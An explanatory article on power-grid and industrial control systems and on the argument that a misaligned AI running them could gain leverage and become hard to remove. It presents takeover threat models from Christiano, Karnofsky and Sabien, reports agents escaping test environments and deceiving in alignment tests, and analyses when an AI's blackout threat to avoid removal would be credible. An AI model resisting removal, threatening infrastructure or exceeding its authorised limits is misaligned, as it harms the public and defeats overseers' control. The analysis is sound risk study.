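# AI in Power Grid Operation and Industrial Control as a Source of Leverage for Misaligned AI

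## How power grids and industrial plants are controlled

An electric power grid connects power stations to customers through transmission and distribution lines. Its operators work in control rooms, using software that measures the network and sends commands to equipment. Refineries, chemical works and water plants have similar control rooms. Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office computers. AI is now entering OT, and some writers on AI risk worry about giving such a role to a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, possibly while appearing to comply. Such an AI might have leverage, meaning power that comes from the heavy losses people would suffer if it misused its role, stopped performing it, or were removed. How much leverage it would have depends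 first on engineering, because a grid has many controllers working at very different speeds, and most of them are far from the control room.

### Why supply must match demand at every moment

Storing electricity in bulk is still expensive, although battery capacity is growing fast, so generators have to produce most power at the instant customers use it. Operators also cannot steer power through the network as they would steer water with valves. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the official report on a 2003 blackout across an area of about 50 million people, explains that alternating current divides among all available paths, with more flowing where the impedance (the opposition to the current) is lower. Operators therefore usually relieve an overloaded line indirectly, by raising output at some power stations and lowering it at others.

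All the large conventional generators on one connected grid turn in step. North America has four such grids, or interconnections: the East, the West, Texas and Quebec. The generators' common speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, nominally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy stored in the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus of supply speeds them up and raises the frequency. Frequency therefore shows how well supply matches demand across the whole interconnection, and anyone can measure it at a wall socket. How quickly it drops after a loss of supply depends partly on how much rotating mass is connected. Large deviations in frequency cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades.

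Voltage is more local than frequency, so a grid can have normal frequency while the area around one city has a voltage problem. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines without doing useful work. Reactive power does not travel far, according to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), written by staff of the US federal energy regulator, so nearby equipment has to supply it. A shortage lowers voltage and can lead to uncontrolled collapse, while a surplus can raise it beyond what the insulation can withstand. Most generators have automatic regulators that hold voltage to a schedule the transmission operator sets in advance.

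### The layers of grid control

Balancing a power grid means keeping generation equal to demand from second to second. This requires several layers of control, and equipment protection acts faster than any of them.

| Layer | Time scale | Who or what decides | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Milliseconds | Preset logic in the device | At the equipment |
| Generator governors | Seconds to about a minute | A speed controller on each machine | At the generator |
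| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | Control-room software, with manual adjustments | Centrally, for one area |
| Dispatch | Minutes | Optimisation software under operators' supervision | Centrally |
| Scheduling | Hours to days | Operators, planners and market bids | Centrally |

A protection relay measures quantities such as current and voltage at one place. When it detects a fault, such as a tree touching a line, it opens a circuit breaker to disconnect the affected section. The encyclopedia article *Electric Power, System Protection, Control, and Monitoring of* defines a high-speed relay as one that operates within 50 milliseconds, or three cycles of a 60-hertz supply. Designers have to balance speed against certainty, because a relay that waits longer can identify a fault more reliably. Many relays reconnect the line after a preset delay in case the fault has cleared.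 If a relay fails to disconnect a fault, a slower back-up relay does so, usually disconnecting a larger area. Other relays measure the grid's frequency and cut off preset blocks of customers if it falls very low, which engineers call load shedding. People exercise judgement when they choose the settings for these relays, long before a fault occurs.

Governors help keep generation and demand in balance. Each one measures its generator's speed and admits more steam, water or fuel when the machine slows, much as cruise control does in a car, and it needs no outside signal. If a large unit in Kentucky fails, the frequency dips from Miami to Toronto, and generators all over the Eastern Interconnection add a little output. Governors stop the fall and stabilise the frequency but do not bring it back to 60 hertz, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC,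 which sets North American reliability standards. Solar farms, batteries and modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and can imitate a spinning machine's response with varying success.

Bringing the frequency back is the work of automatic generation control, the fastest layer that operates from a central place. Each balancing authority (the organisation that matches generation to demand within one area) calculates a quantity called area control error. Leaving out small corrections for meter errors and accumulated clock drift, the formula is:

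ACE = (A − S) − 10B(F − F₀)

Here A is the actual net flow of power out of the area and S is the scheduled flow, both in megawatts. F is the measured frequency and F₀ is the scheduled frequency. B, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, sets how much the area should help its neighbours correct a frequency deviation. In NERC's example, an area has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, the frequency is 60.01 hertz, and B is −50. The first term is −10, and the second adds 5 because the frequency is slightly high and the area should be helping to lower it. The result is −5, so the area should generate 5 megawatts more. Software repeats the calculation at least every six seconds and signals the participating generators to raise or lower their output. A dispatcher can also make adjustments by hand.

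Dispatch is the process of deciding how much each power station, battery or flexible customer should produce or consume over the next minutes or hours. In its simplest form, it means choosing outputs p₁ to pₙ that minimise the total cost c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ, while the outputs add up to demand, every generator stays within its limits and no line carries more than it safely can. In the organised US markets, software solves a much larger version of this problem about every five minutes, using generators' bids as the costs. Operators remain responsible for the limits the software uses, and they depart from the cheapest solution when reliability requires it.

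A gas turbine can start within minutes, but a steam plant may need several hours, so someone has to decide the day before which plants will run, based on forecasts of demand and weather. The forecasts matter because the power needed from these plants can change quickly. In a chart from the California grid operator, reprinted by FERC, sources other than solar have to add roughly 13,000 megawatts in three hours as the sun sets. The faster layers of control can only partly make up for a bad schedule, because they can use only plants that are already running or can start quickly.

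### The N-1 rule

When a power line fails, the electricity it was carrying shifts immediately to other lines and can overload them. If those lines fail too, the overloads can spread in a cascading failure. To prevent this, operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires them to run the grid so that, at any time, it could lose any single generator, line or other element and keep the remaining equipment within its emergency limits. For example, two parallel lines that can each carry 1,000 megawatts may together carry only about 1,000, because if one trips, the other has to carry the whole flow.

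After a loss, the grid may no longer meet the N-1 rule. The operators then have to identify the new worst case and adjust generation or flows until the system could survive that too, as soon as practical and within 30 minutes at most. The N-1 margin gives them that half hour, which is workable for a trained person. Some areas also guard against two simultaneous losses, but it is unclear how many. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wrote in 2004 that a few did, while FERC wrote "most areas" in a passage that otherwise closely follows the 2004 wording.

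Two terms describe what can happen in events the rule does not cover. Black start means restarting a grid from a total shutdown. Generators that need no outside power supply the first electricity, which operators use to bring back other power stations and, step by step, the network. Islanding means running part of a grid separately from the rest, with its own generation and balancing. Operators can do this on purpose, or a severe disturbance can break an interconnection into islands, each with its own frequency and its own surplus or shortage of power.

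### The control room: SCADA and the energy management system

Operators monitor the grid through two systems. SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition, gathers measurements from remote sites and sends commands back to them. For balancing, it typically collects readings every two to six seconds. The energy management system (EMS) is software that uses these readings to estimate the state of the whole grid, even though the measurements are incomplete and not taken at exactly the same time. It also simulates possible equipment losses to check the N-1 rule, and supports dispatch. Automatic generation control usually runs inside the EMS.

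People still make the decisions that these systems inform. In *eGridGPT*, a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe operators who have passed a national examination, trained on their own network and learned to reach agreement with colleagues before acting. They attribute the continued reliance on people largely to decision-support technology that was not yet good enough for control rooms. Operators also have long documents to consult. The NERC standards alone ran to 1,926 pages, regional and company procedures add more, and an operator may have to find the right passage during an emergency.

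No single control room runs the whole United States grid. FERC counts about 101 balancing authorities and 174 transmission operators in the country. Above them are reliability coordinators, which have final authority over wide regions. There are 13 in the Eastern Interconnection, two in the Western and one in Texas. In most places, an AI in a single control room would control balancing for only one area. Texas is an exception because one organisation, ERCOT, balances the entire interconnection. Some devices in the field also operate without commands from a control centre. Relays follow their own programming and governors respond to the machines they are attached to, so both would keep working, at least for a time, if the control centre stopped working.

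### Control in a process plant

A refinery or chemical plant uses the same elements, placed closer together. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the control loop as the basic unit. A sensor measures a variable such as temperature. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction, which an actuator such as a valve carries out. Loops can be nested, so that one loop's output becomes another's set point, and cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

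Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run stored instructions, control individual machines or stages of the process. A distributed control system (DCS) coordinates many local controllers across one site, sending them set points and collecting their readings. Operators watch on screens, change set points, and can take over completely where the design allows manual mode. Power stations are also controlled this way. A station's DCS runs the boilers and turbines and exchanges data with the grid's SCADA system to match output to demand.

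Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate control system with its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Traditionally it was not connected to the ordinary control system, so a fault in one could not disable the other. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate, and some vendors sell them as a single product. This matters if an AI controls the plant, because the safety system can check the AI only as long as the AI cannot alter it. NIST also advises owners to leave the key switches on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. A plant has one advantage over a grid, because shutting it down is often enough to make it safe, while shutting down a grid causes a blackout.

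The Purdue model is a common way of dividing industrial networks into levels. Level 0 contains the sensors and actuators, and level 1 contains the local controllers, such as PLCs. Level 2 contains SCADA, the DCS and the operators' screens. Level 3 contains site-wide supervision and databases of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. On a grid, circuit breakers would be level 0, and relays and governors would be level 1. The EMS fits less neatly because it supervises a region rather than a site, but its work is closest to level 3. NIST recommends firewalls that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer on level 4 cannot reach a controller directly. Some owners go further and install gateways that let data pass in only one direction.

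### Four kinds of automation

"AI" covers very different things in this setting. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, counts even some hand-written control logic as a non-learning form of AI. By that definition, AI has run factories for decades, so knowing that a plant uses AI is not very informative. It is more useful to know whether people wrote the system's rules or it learned them from data, and whether its output controls physical equipment.

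Conventional automation follows rules that people wrote. Relays, governors, PLC programs and automatic generation control all work this way, as does the dispatch optimiser, however complicated its calculation. These systems can fail badly, but engineers can read their rules and test them beforehand.

A machine-learned predictor derives its rules from data and produces an estimate or a warning, such as a forecast of tomorrow's demand or an alert that a pump is about to fail. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes forecasting uses like these and tools that give operators real-time recommendations. A predictor does not open breakers itself, but it can cause harm indirectly if people or software schedule too few power stations because they relied on its forecast.

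The output of a learned controller is itself an action. Developers often train these controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions in a simulator and learns to favour those that score well. PNNL, a US national laboratory, gives the example of HADREC, which applies this method to real-time emergency control of the grid. Nobody writes down the rule such a controller follows, so engineers have to infer from tests how it will behave in untested conditions.

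A language-model agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. A language-model assistant only advises. The eGridGPT design by Choi and colleagues is an assistant. It would search procedures, simulate options and recommend one, but could not carry out its recommendation. An operator makes the final decision, partly because the software cannot be legally accountable. Engineers call this a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an AI's action before it takes effect. According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at Purdue levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. CISA also notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different answers, which is a drawback in a controller.

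The relays and automatic generation control that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force described were already routine in 2003 and act faster than any operator could, so AI would not be introducing speed to the control room. People still make the slower decisions: whether to believe a strange reading, when to abandon the cheapest dispatch, how to handle a situation the procedures did not foresee, and whether to cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest. Giving a learned controller or a language-model agent authority over those decisions would mean handing over judgement, which is a different kind of handover from earlier automation.

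## The argument that an AI running the grid would be hard to remove

No single author has set out the whole case. Its parts come from essays and talks on AI risk that appeared between 2019 and 2025, and most of them mention power grids in passing or not at all. Put together and applied to a grid, they make an argument in five steps:

1. Grid operators hand more and more decisions to AI, because it makes them better or more cheaply than people do.
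2. The staff, skills and procedures that used to do the work wither, so going back would mean worse service or blackouts.
3. Everyone can see what removing the AI would cost, while experts dispute the danger of keeping it, so people put the removal off.
4. The AI is misaligned, and it behaves well for as long as good behaviour serves its goals.
5. When good behaviour stops serving those goals, the AI's role lets it do so much harm that people either cannot remove it or will not pay the price.

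Delegation, lost skills and delay could make even a well-behaved AI hard to remove, as a city's only bridge is, but few people would worry about that. The argument therefore needs evidence about how utilities work and separate evidence about how AI systems behave.

### Handing over the grid and not taking it back

Duncan Sabien gives the fullest account of delegation and delay in his essay *Takeover Not Required* (14 March 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants AI developers to stop before their systems become too powerful to control, published it in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. Sabien expects people to willingly give AI control of infrastructure such as the power grid, the financial system and the internet, because AI makes things cheaper and better. In 2016 Google used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy it used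 to cool servers by 40 per cent. Once people have a saving like that, they plan around it and start to see the old way of working as wasteful.

The argument also holds that competition will weaken human checks. Sabien imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team study every recommendation before acting on it. The other does what the AI recommends and makes far more money, because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day. This example applies only partly to the grid. A balancing authority has no rival in its own area, so it does not lose customers to a less careful competitor, and it answers to regulators for its reliability. The example fits the owners of power stations and batteries much better, because they compete with each other.

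According to this argument, taking back control gets harder over time because each improvement in the AI increases the harm from removing it. If a hospital goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200 with AI, returning to its old methods would let 100 more people die every week. Those who want to remove the AI also have to persuade everyone else. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics replied that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary minute of dimmed lights. A shutdown of several days to counter a danger that many people deny would meet far more resistance.

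The Edison story, though, is about switching off a whole country, and Sabien's hardest case is switching off advanced AI everywhere. Removing one AI from one control room doesn't require that kind of agreement. A reliability coordinator has final authority over its region, and operators already cut off some customers without public debate when that is the only way to save the rest of the grid. Sabien's argument is much stronger if the same AI works in most control rooms and also in hospitals and banks, because a serious flaw found in one place would then be a reason to remove it from all of them at once. On the podcast AXRP (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that if people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose a rollback, and most of them would be AIs.

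### Christiano's correlated automation failure

The best-known source for the steps about misalignment is *What failure looks like*, which Christiano posted in March 2019. Training a machine-learning system amounts to trying out an enormous number of policies (ways of choosing actions) and keeping those that score well. Christiano worried that a policy aimed at gaining influence would also score well, since doing the job properly is a good way to gain influence. He did not know how often training would produce such policies. Many different goals would lead a capable system to seek influence, which suggests that it would happen often. But training changes a policy in small steps, and it might settle on roughly the intended goal before the system is sophisticated enough to scheme.

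Early on, the influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful and look harmless. Some would fail visibly, and people would deal with those failures. But a society that is good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten it into an expensive response. Its dependence on the systems would keep growing until it could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop doing their jobs at around the same time. Until then, a system that misbehaved would lose its place when people recovered, but past that point it may expect to have more influence after the catastrophe than it would get by continuing to cooperate.

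Christiano thought the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, the shock causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures push conditions further from what the other systems were trained on, so those fail too, and frightened people cause further failures. This resembles a cascading failure on a power grid, though the post never mentions grids. He found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand such a breakdown without a large and perhaps very expensive effort beforehand to reduce their dependence on the machines. Unlike the survivors of an ordinary disaster, who can rebuild, these survivors would share the world with influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to get rid of.

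The post gives less explanation of why the failures would coincide. The systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to prevent one and to restrain each other. They would gain from a breakdown only if they expected people to take their influence away otherwise, or if they expected to seize much more during it. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Christiano said that the failure would affect "some class of AIs produced in a certain way" rather than every electronic device. If a hundred grid control rooms used models from one developer, they could share a flaw. The N-1 rule, which prepares a grid to lose any single element, offers little protection against the same mistake in every control room.

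A listener at that talk objected that society already depends this much on the grid, since a large fraction of humanity would die if it went down. Christiano found this plausible, but said that people would probably have been OK if every deep-learning system had turned against them in February 2023. Society can therefore depend on electricity without depending on AI. The argument applies only if AI makes the decisions that keep the electricity flowing, and so far operators have largely used it for forecasting and advice.

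### AIs that already have jobs

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a related case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in June 2022. He argued that AI would not have to be cleverer than people to overpower them, because there could be so many copies of it. He assumed that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for about a year each.

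Companies would put these copies to work throughout the economy because it is profitable. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly do their jobs and wait until they can act together, just as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. He acknowledged that if the AIs' intentions became clear too early, people could shut down the few areas where most of the servers stood. A job therefore gives an AI time and resources but does not protect it from removal. Karnofsky thought AIs could use these to obtain servers that people cannot reach, by making money, recruiting human allies or threatening people in key positions.

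Karnofsky assumed that the AIs wanted to overthrow humanity and left the reasons for later. Christiano's reasons were theoretical. Events in 2026 add some evidence. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These cases show that current training does not reliably keep agents inside the limits people set, which would be a serious fault in a system with access to circuit breakers. They do not show that an agent has lasting goals of its own, or that it would behave well for years to keep a job. An agent may break a limit only because the limit blocks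 the task its users set. The developers also found these problems, whereas the argument about the grid depends on misalignment that stays hidden until people rely on the AI.

### Four ways an AI could use the role

"Leverage" covers several quite different things that an AI in a control room might do.

The AI could cause damage by operating equipment in a way that breaks it or by letting a disturbance spread. This would weaken people, which might matter a great deal in the kind of crisis Christiano describes. But once the AI has done the damage, it can bargain only with the threat of more.

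The AI could also threaten damage to get something, such as more computers or a promise that nobody will switch it off. This use most resembles blackmail and, unlike the others, has the drawback for the AI of revealing to everyone that it is misaligned.

Withholding service is closer to a strike, in which the AI stops balancing or dispatching, or does so only for some customers. On today's grids, relays and governors would keep working for a time without the control centre, which would limit the initial disruption. The disruption would grow as schedules went out of date and small errors went uncorrected, until people ran the grid without the AI.

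Finally, as in Sabien's case, people could keep the AI on because removing it would be disruptive and expensive. The AI would not need to do anything hostile or even mention its removal. Managers could decide on their own that a year of retraining staff and higher bills is worse than a risk they cannot measure, then decide the same thing the following year. These delays would give a misaligned AI more time, which Karnofsky's scenario depends on.

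### Taking back control, restarting and repairing

The leverage an AI gains from running the grid depends on how long people would suffer if they removed it. Writers often conflate three periods. The time to take back control is how long people need to remove the AI and do its work by other means. The time to restart is how long it takes to restore supply after a shutdown when the equipment is intact. The time to repair is how long it takes to replace physically damaged equipment. One can be long while the others are short. An operator might disconnect an AI within minutes but wait a year for a transformer, or have an undamaged grid but nobody who knows how to run it.

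An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a region's electricity supports $1 billion of economic output a day, and that losses are proportional to the share of demand that goes unmet. Reserves, meaning backup generators, emergency imports and customers who can wait, cover 10 per cent of demand for as long as necessary. With supply and reserves both written as shares of normal demand, the loss on any day is:

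loss = $1 billion × max(0, 1 − supply − reserves)

In the fast-reversion case, the AI shuts the whole grid down but breaks nothing. People take back control during the first day and restart the grid over the next two days. In the slow-repair case, people take back control immediately and there is no blackout, but broken equipment keeps supply at 85 per cent of demand for 300 days.

| Day | Supply, fast reversion | Loss, fast reversion | Supply, slow repair | Loss, slow repair |
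|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $900 million | 85% | $50 million |
| 2 | 40% | $500 million | 85% | $50 million |
| 3 | 80% | $100 million | 85% | $50 million |
| 4 to 300 | 100% | None | 85% | $50 million a day |
| Total | | $1.5 billion | | $15 billion |

The blackout is 18 times worse on the first day, but the slow repair costs ten times as much in the end. The cost of the slow repair depends heavily on the reserves. It would be zero, however long the repair took, if the reserves covered 15 per cent of demand instead of 10, and $30 billion if they covered 5 per cent.

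Now suppose the region has lost the people who could run the grid without the AI, so taking back control takes 30 days instead of one. The shutdown then costs $27.6 billion, nearly twice as much as the slow repair, even though the AI hasn't damaged any equipment. The true cost would probably be higher, because the harm grows more than proportionally as diesel tanks run dry and a total blackout stops water pumps and telephones. Whether crews can run a grid by hand therefore matters at least as much as how long a replacement transformer takes to arrive.

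Another reason to keep the periods apart is that losses give the AI leverage only if people can avoid them by leaving it in place. In the slow-repair case, once the equipment is broken, people lose the $15 billion whether or not they keep the AI, so the loss is no reason to keep it. The long repair gives the AI leverage only as a threat before the damage is done, and only if people cannot remove the AI before it acts. Evidence that transformers take years to replace shows that sabotage would be very costly, but it does not by itself show that the AI would be hard to remove.

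### Would the AI cut off its own power?

The main objection is that an AI needs the grid too. A post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses this point to argue against the idea that a very capable AI might suddenly kill everyone. Data centres run on electricity from an external grid, people run the power stations, and many parts break and need replacing. The AI's processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them depends on one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, where engineers at a few companies carry much of the knowledge in their heads. An AI that killed these people would lose its electricity and its supply of new processors.

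The post also addresses three replies. The AI might learn to do all this work itself, but it could not be sure of succeeding without practice, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It might persuade or coerce the workers, but there are a great many of them in many countries. If it does not care whether it survives, it probably has no long-term goals, which largely removes the usual reason for expecting it to seize power.

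This is a good argument against killing everybody at once, but a blackout is a much smaller act. The processors' lifetime also counts against the objection, because an AI with working chips could go for years before it had to make new ones. The objection does not apply where people keep the AI on because removing it would cause harm, since an AI that needs electricity has good reason to run the grid well. It does apply where the AI damages the grid, makes threats or withholds service, and the replies in those cases concern how much electricity the AI itself would lose.

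The AI in a control room may run on the utility's own computers, but other copies of it can run anywhere. A blackout in Texas, which has its own interconnection, does not by itself cut power to a data centre running a copy in Virginia.

Another possibility is selective supply. Whoever controls dispatch and switching has some say over who loses power, and a grid with most of its customers disconnected needs far less generation. But the area that keeps its power would have to run as an island, which is difficult during a blackout even when everyone cooperates. Relays there would still disconnect equipment regardless of the control room's commands, and field crews could open a switch by hand.

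The AI could also rely on stored energy. Data centres keep diesel generators for emergencies, solar panels need no fuel deliveries, and some hydroelectric and nuclear plants might run for weeks with little attention. These would keep an AI running through a short blackout, but in a long one they would power only a fraction of its computers, and the AI would need people to deliver fuel and make repairs.

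### Data centres with their own generation

The reply that has gained the most ground recently is that some data centres no longer need the grid. Developers in the United States have rushed to build gas plants on their own sites because a grid connection can take years. Engineers call this behind-the-meter power because it is on the customer's side of the utility's meter. The research firm Cleanview counted 46 US data centres planning 56 gigawatts of it, according to the American Public Power Association. That was about 30 per cent of all planned data-centre capacity in the country, and developers had announced 90 per cent of it in 2025. By mid-2026, *Bypassing the Grid*, by Cleanview's chief executive, Michael Thomas, counted 59 data centres and about 90 gigawatts. In November, Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) put the total above 115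 gigawatts, more than twice California's peak demand. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports a higher count by the energy consultancy BloombergNEF, 165 gigawatts for the United States, but warns that this is not a forecast of what developers will build.

Far less on-site gas power is running than is planned. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported in March that data centres worldwide had just 2 gigawatts in operation. Thomas found about the same amount in the United States in mid-2026, three-quarters of it at xAI's two Colossus sites outside Memphis. Of the 90 gigawatts on his list, 60 per cent had only been announced or were in early planning.

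Operating capacity has since risen to 4.9 gigawatts, with another 15.8 under construction, according to Newsroom America. The construction figure is hard to reconcile with Cleanview's earlier ones. Thomas's mid-2026 percentages imply about 1.1 gigawatts under construction, and his *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026), from October, reports that this amount roughly quadrupled, which would make it between 4 and 5. Cleanview replaced its periodic reports with a daily tracker that month and may have changed what it counts. The growth in operating capacity looks more reliable, because Thomas also wrote that it had nearly doubled.

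Some data centers with behind-the-meter power also use the grid or plan to. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that in July the risk analysis firm Occam Edge knew of only 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would use on-site power as their main supply. Colossus 1 started without a grid connection and now has one. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, and Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* notes that this site is also meant to connect eventually. Many of the on-site plants are intended to be temporary, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), although their owners may find it profitable to keep them running.

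*US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grid still served most of the US data-centre load in June 2026, but forecasts that on-site plants will power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. Equipment orders lend that forecast some support. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) counted 75 gigawatts of binding orders by September. At present, a long nationwide blackout would take away most, but not all, of the American computers an AI could run on. The objection from power is weakening and could be much weaker by the end of the decade.

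A data centre with a private power plant can run without the grid, but it still depends on people. Other companies operate the pipelines that supply its gas, and its turbines can break down. Axios describes a small off-grid data centre in Virginia that lost its turbines for 24 hours in July and had to run on diesel, and a site in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, that reportedly went offline for days at a time because of trouble with its power and cooling equipment. In New Mexico, one state official delayed a project of about 2.5 gigawatts by refusing a pipeline. However, private power does change who can switch an AI off. A utility can disconnect an ordinary data centre from outside, but when the site makes its own power, the authorities need the owner's cooperation or have to cut off the gas.

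### Would people believe a threat?

If carrying out a threat would hurt the AI, people may decide that it is bluffing. A little algebra helps to show when they would be right. Let K be the value the AI places on keeping its role, and R the value of whatever it would still have after removal. Let H be the harm it would do to itself by carrying out the threat, and q the probability that doing so would make people give up the removal. An AI that cares only about these consequences does better by carrying out the threat than by accepting removal when:

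q(K − R) > H

Distant copies, stored energy and private power plants all make H smaller, which makes a threat easier to believe. Some of them also make R larger, because an AI with somewhere else secure to run loses less when it is removed from one control room, and this makes the threat harder to believe. A short, partial power cut harms the AI much less than wrecking the grid would, so a threat to cause one should be easier to believe, though it is also less likely to change people's minds.

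The probability q depends on whether people can still be stopped from taking back control. Once they have taken it back, the AI cannot restore service in exchange for anything, so q is zero and the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. A quick removal therefore takes away both its motive and its means. A slow removal is the worst kind, because for weeks the AI still runs part of the grid while everyone knows it will be removed, so it has little to lose and can still act. An AI might try to counter a quick removal by arranging in advance for the harm to follow automatically, but this would deter people only if they knew about it, and once they knew, they could start looking for the mechanism.

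An AI that threatened to black out a city would also end the disagreement that kept it in place. In Sabien's account, people fail to act because they cannot agree that there is a danger. People might still give in to the threat, as governments sometimes do when an opponent can hurt them badly, but they would immediately start training crews and building reserves, which would steadily weaken the AI's position. A misaligned AI therefore has good reason to make no threats and to run the grid well while people are content to keep it. A well-aligned AI would also run the grid well, so the operators could not tell from years of good service which kind they had.

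## What AI does in control rooms and plants today

An AI can gain leverage from running a grid only if people let it run one, and so far they mostly have not. In a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC distinguished three ways a control room might use it: decision support, co-pilot and active control. Roughly, the software informs people in the first, recommends an action in the second and acts in the third. NERC said the operator should have the final say, but an operator who formally has it and accepts every recommendation is in effect letting the software decide.

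### Forecasting in Texas

In August 2025, ERCOT had two machine-learning forecasting tools in service, both of which only provide information. One estimates how much energy the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, in total and individually. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are customers such as cryptocurrency miners that can cut their demand quickly. Each tool forecasts two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The software averages separate predictions from seven kinds of model, and a neural network adds another forecast for some kinds of extreme weather.

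Averaging the forecasts limits the effect of one bad model. If six of the seven models are right and the other overestimates the stored energy by 700 megawatt-hours, the average is only 100 megawatt-hours too high. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the models share, and models that learn from the same records tend to share errors. Operators would notice a wrong forecast fairly soon, because within hours they can compare it with what the batteries hold. To cause serious trouble, a misaligned forecaster would have to be accurate nearly all the time and then wrong on an evening when supply was tight, and the operators would still have their reserves.

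Small, persistent errors are harder to catch. ERCOT's market staff use hand-written rules to look for anomalies in real-time prices. Most of these anomalies come from bad data entering the dispatch software, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT was developing a machine-learning tool to find them sooner, though it too would only inform staff. The delay suggests that people might not notice a dispatch system that is always slightly wrong, whether the cause is a faulty input or a misaligned AI.

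ERCOT listed language models only among its potential uses of AI. They might one day search manuals, sift SCADA data and recommend emergency actions such as load shedding. ERCOT said adoption has been slow because its data are incomplete and scattered, it has hired people for their knowledge of power systems rather than machine learning, and engineers hesitate to trust a model whose reasoning they cannot follow. It also said NERC's cybersecurity standards make it hard to use cloud computing.

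Other operators described a similar position in 2024. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, concluded in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI had enormous potential but would take time to deliver it. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from a network of system operators, describes chatbots that answer employees' questions about company policies and desk procedures. Researchers were still working out what to study in automated decision support.

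### Outage reports in California

MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator, CAISO, would pilot Genie, a generative AI program from the software company OATI, on outage reports. The reports describe lines, transformers and other equipment that is out of service or soon will be. CAISO's engineers had been scanning them for keywords, reading the notes and loading each item into software that calculates the effect on the grid. Genie informs the engineers by scanning the reports and writing a summary. CAISO said it might automate more functions if the pilot went well.

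An OATI executive explained that Genie is attractive because, even at less than a minute per report, reading 200 or 300 reports adds up. At a full minute each, 300 reports take five hours. Checking every summary against the original report would take engineers just as long, so the time saved depends on leaving most of the reports unread. That may be a sensible tradeoff, since tired people miss things too, but an outage that Genie missed could then be left out of the calculations without anyone deciding to exclude it.

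A year later, OATI convened practitioners from CAISO, PNNL and EPRI, a power industry research institute, at an engineering conference in Montreal to discuss which generative and agentic AI tools run in control rooms and what they deliver. In its account of the panel, *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, OATI acknowledges that a single wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage and that operators often have less institutional experience to draw on than their predecessors did. OATI sells this kind of software and CAISO is its customer, so the panel is better evidence that such tools have reached control rooms than of how well they work there.

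### Assistants that suggest actions

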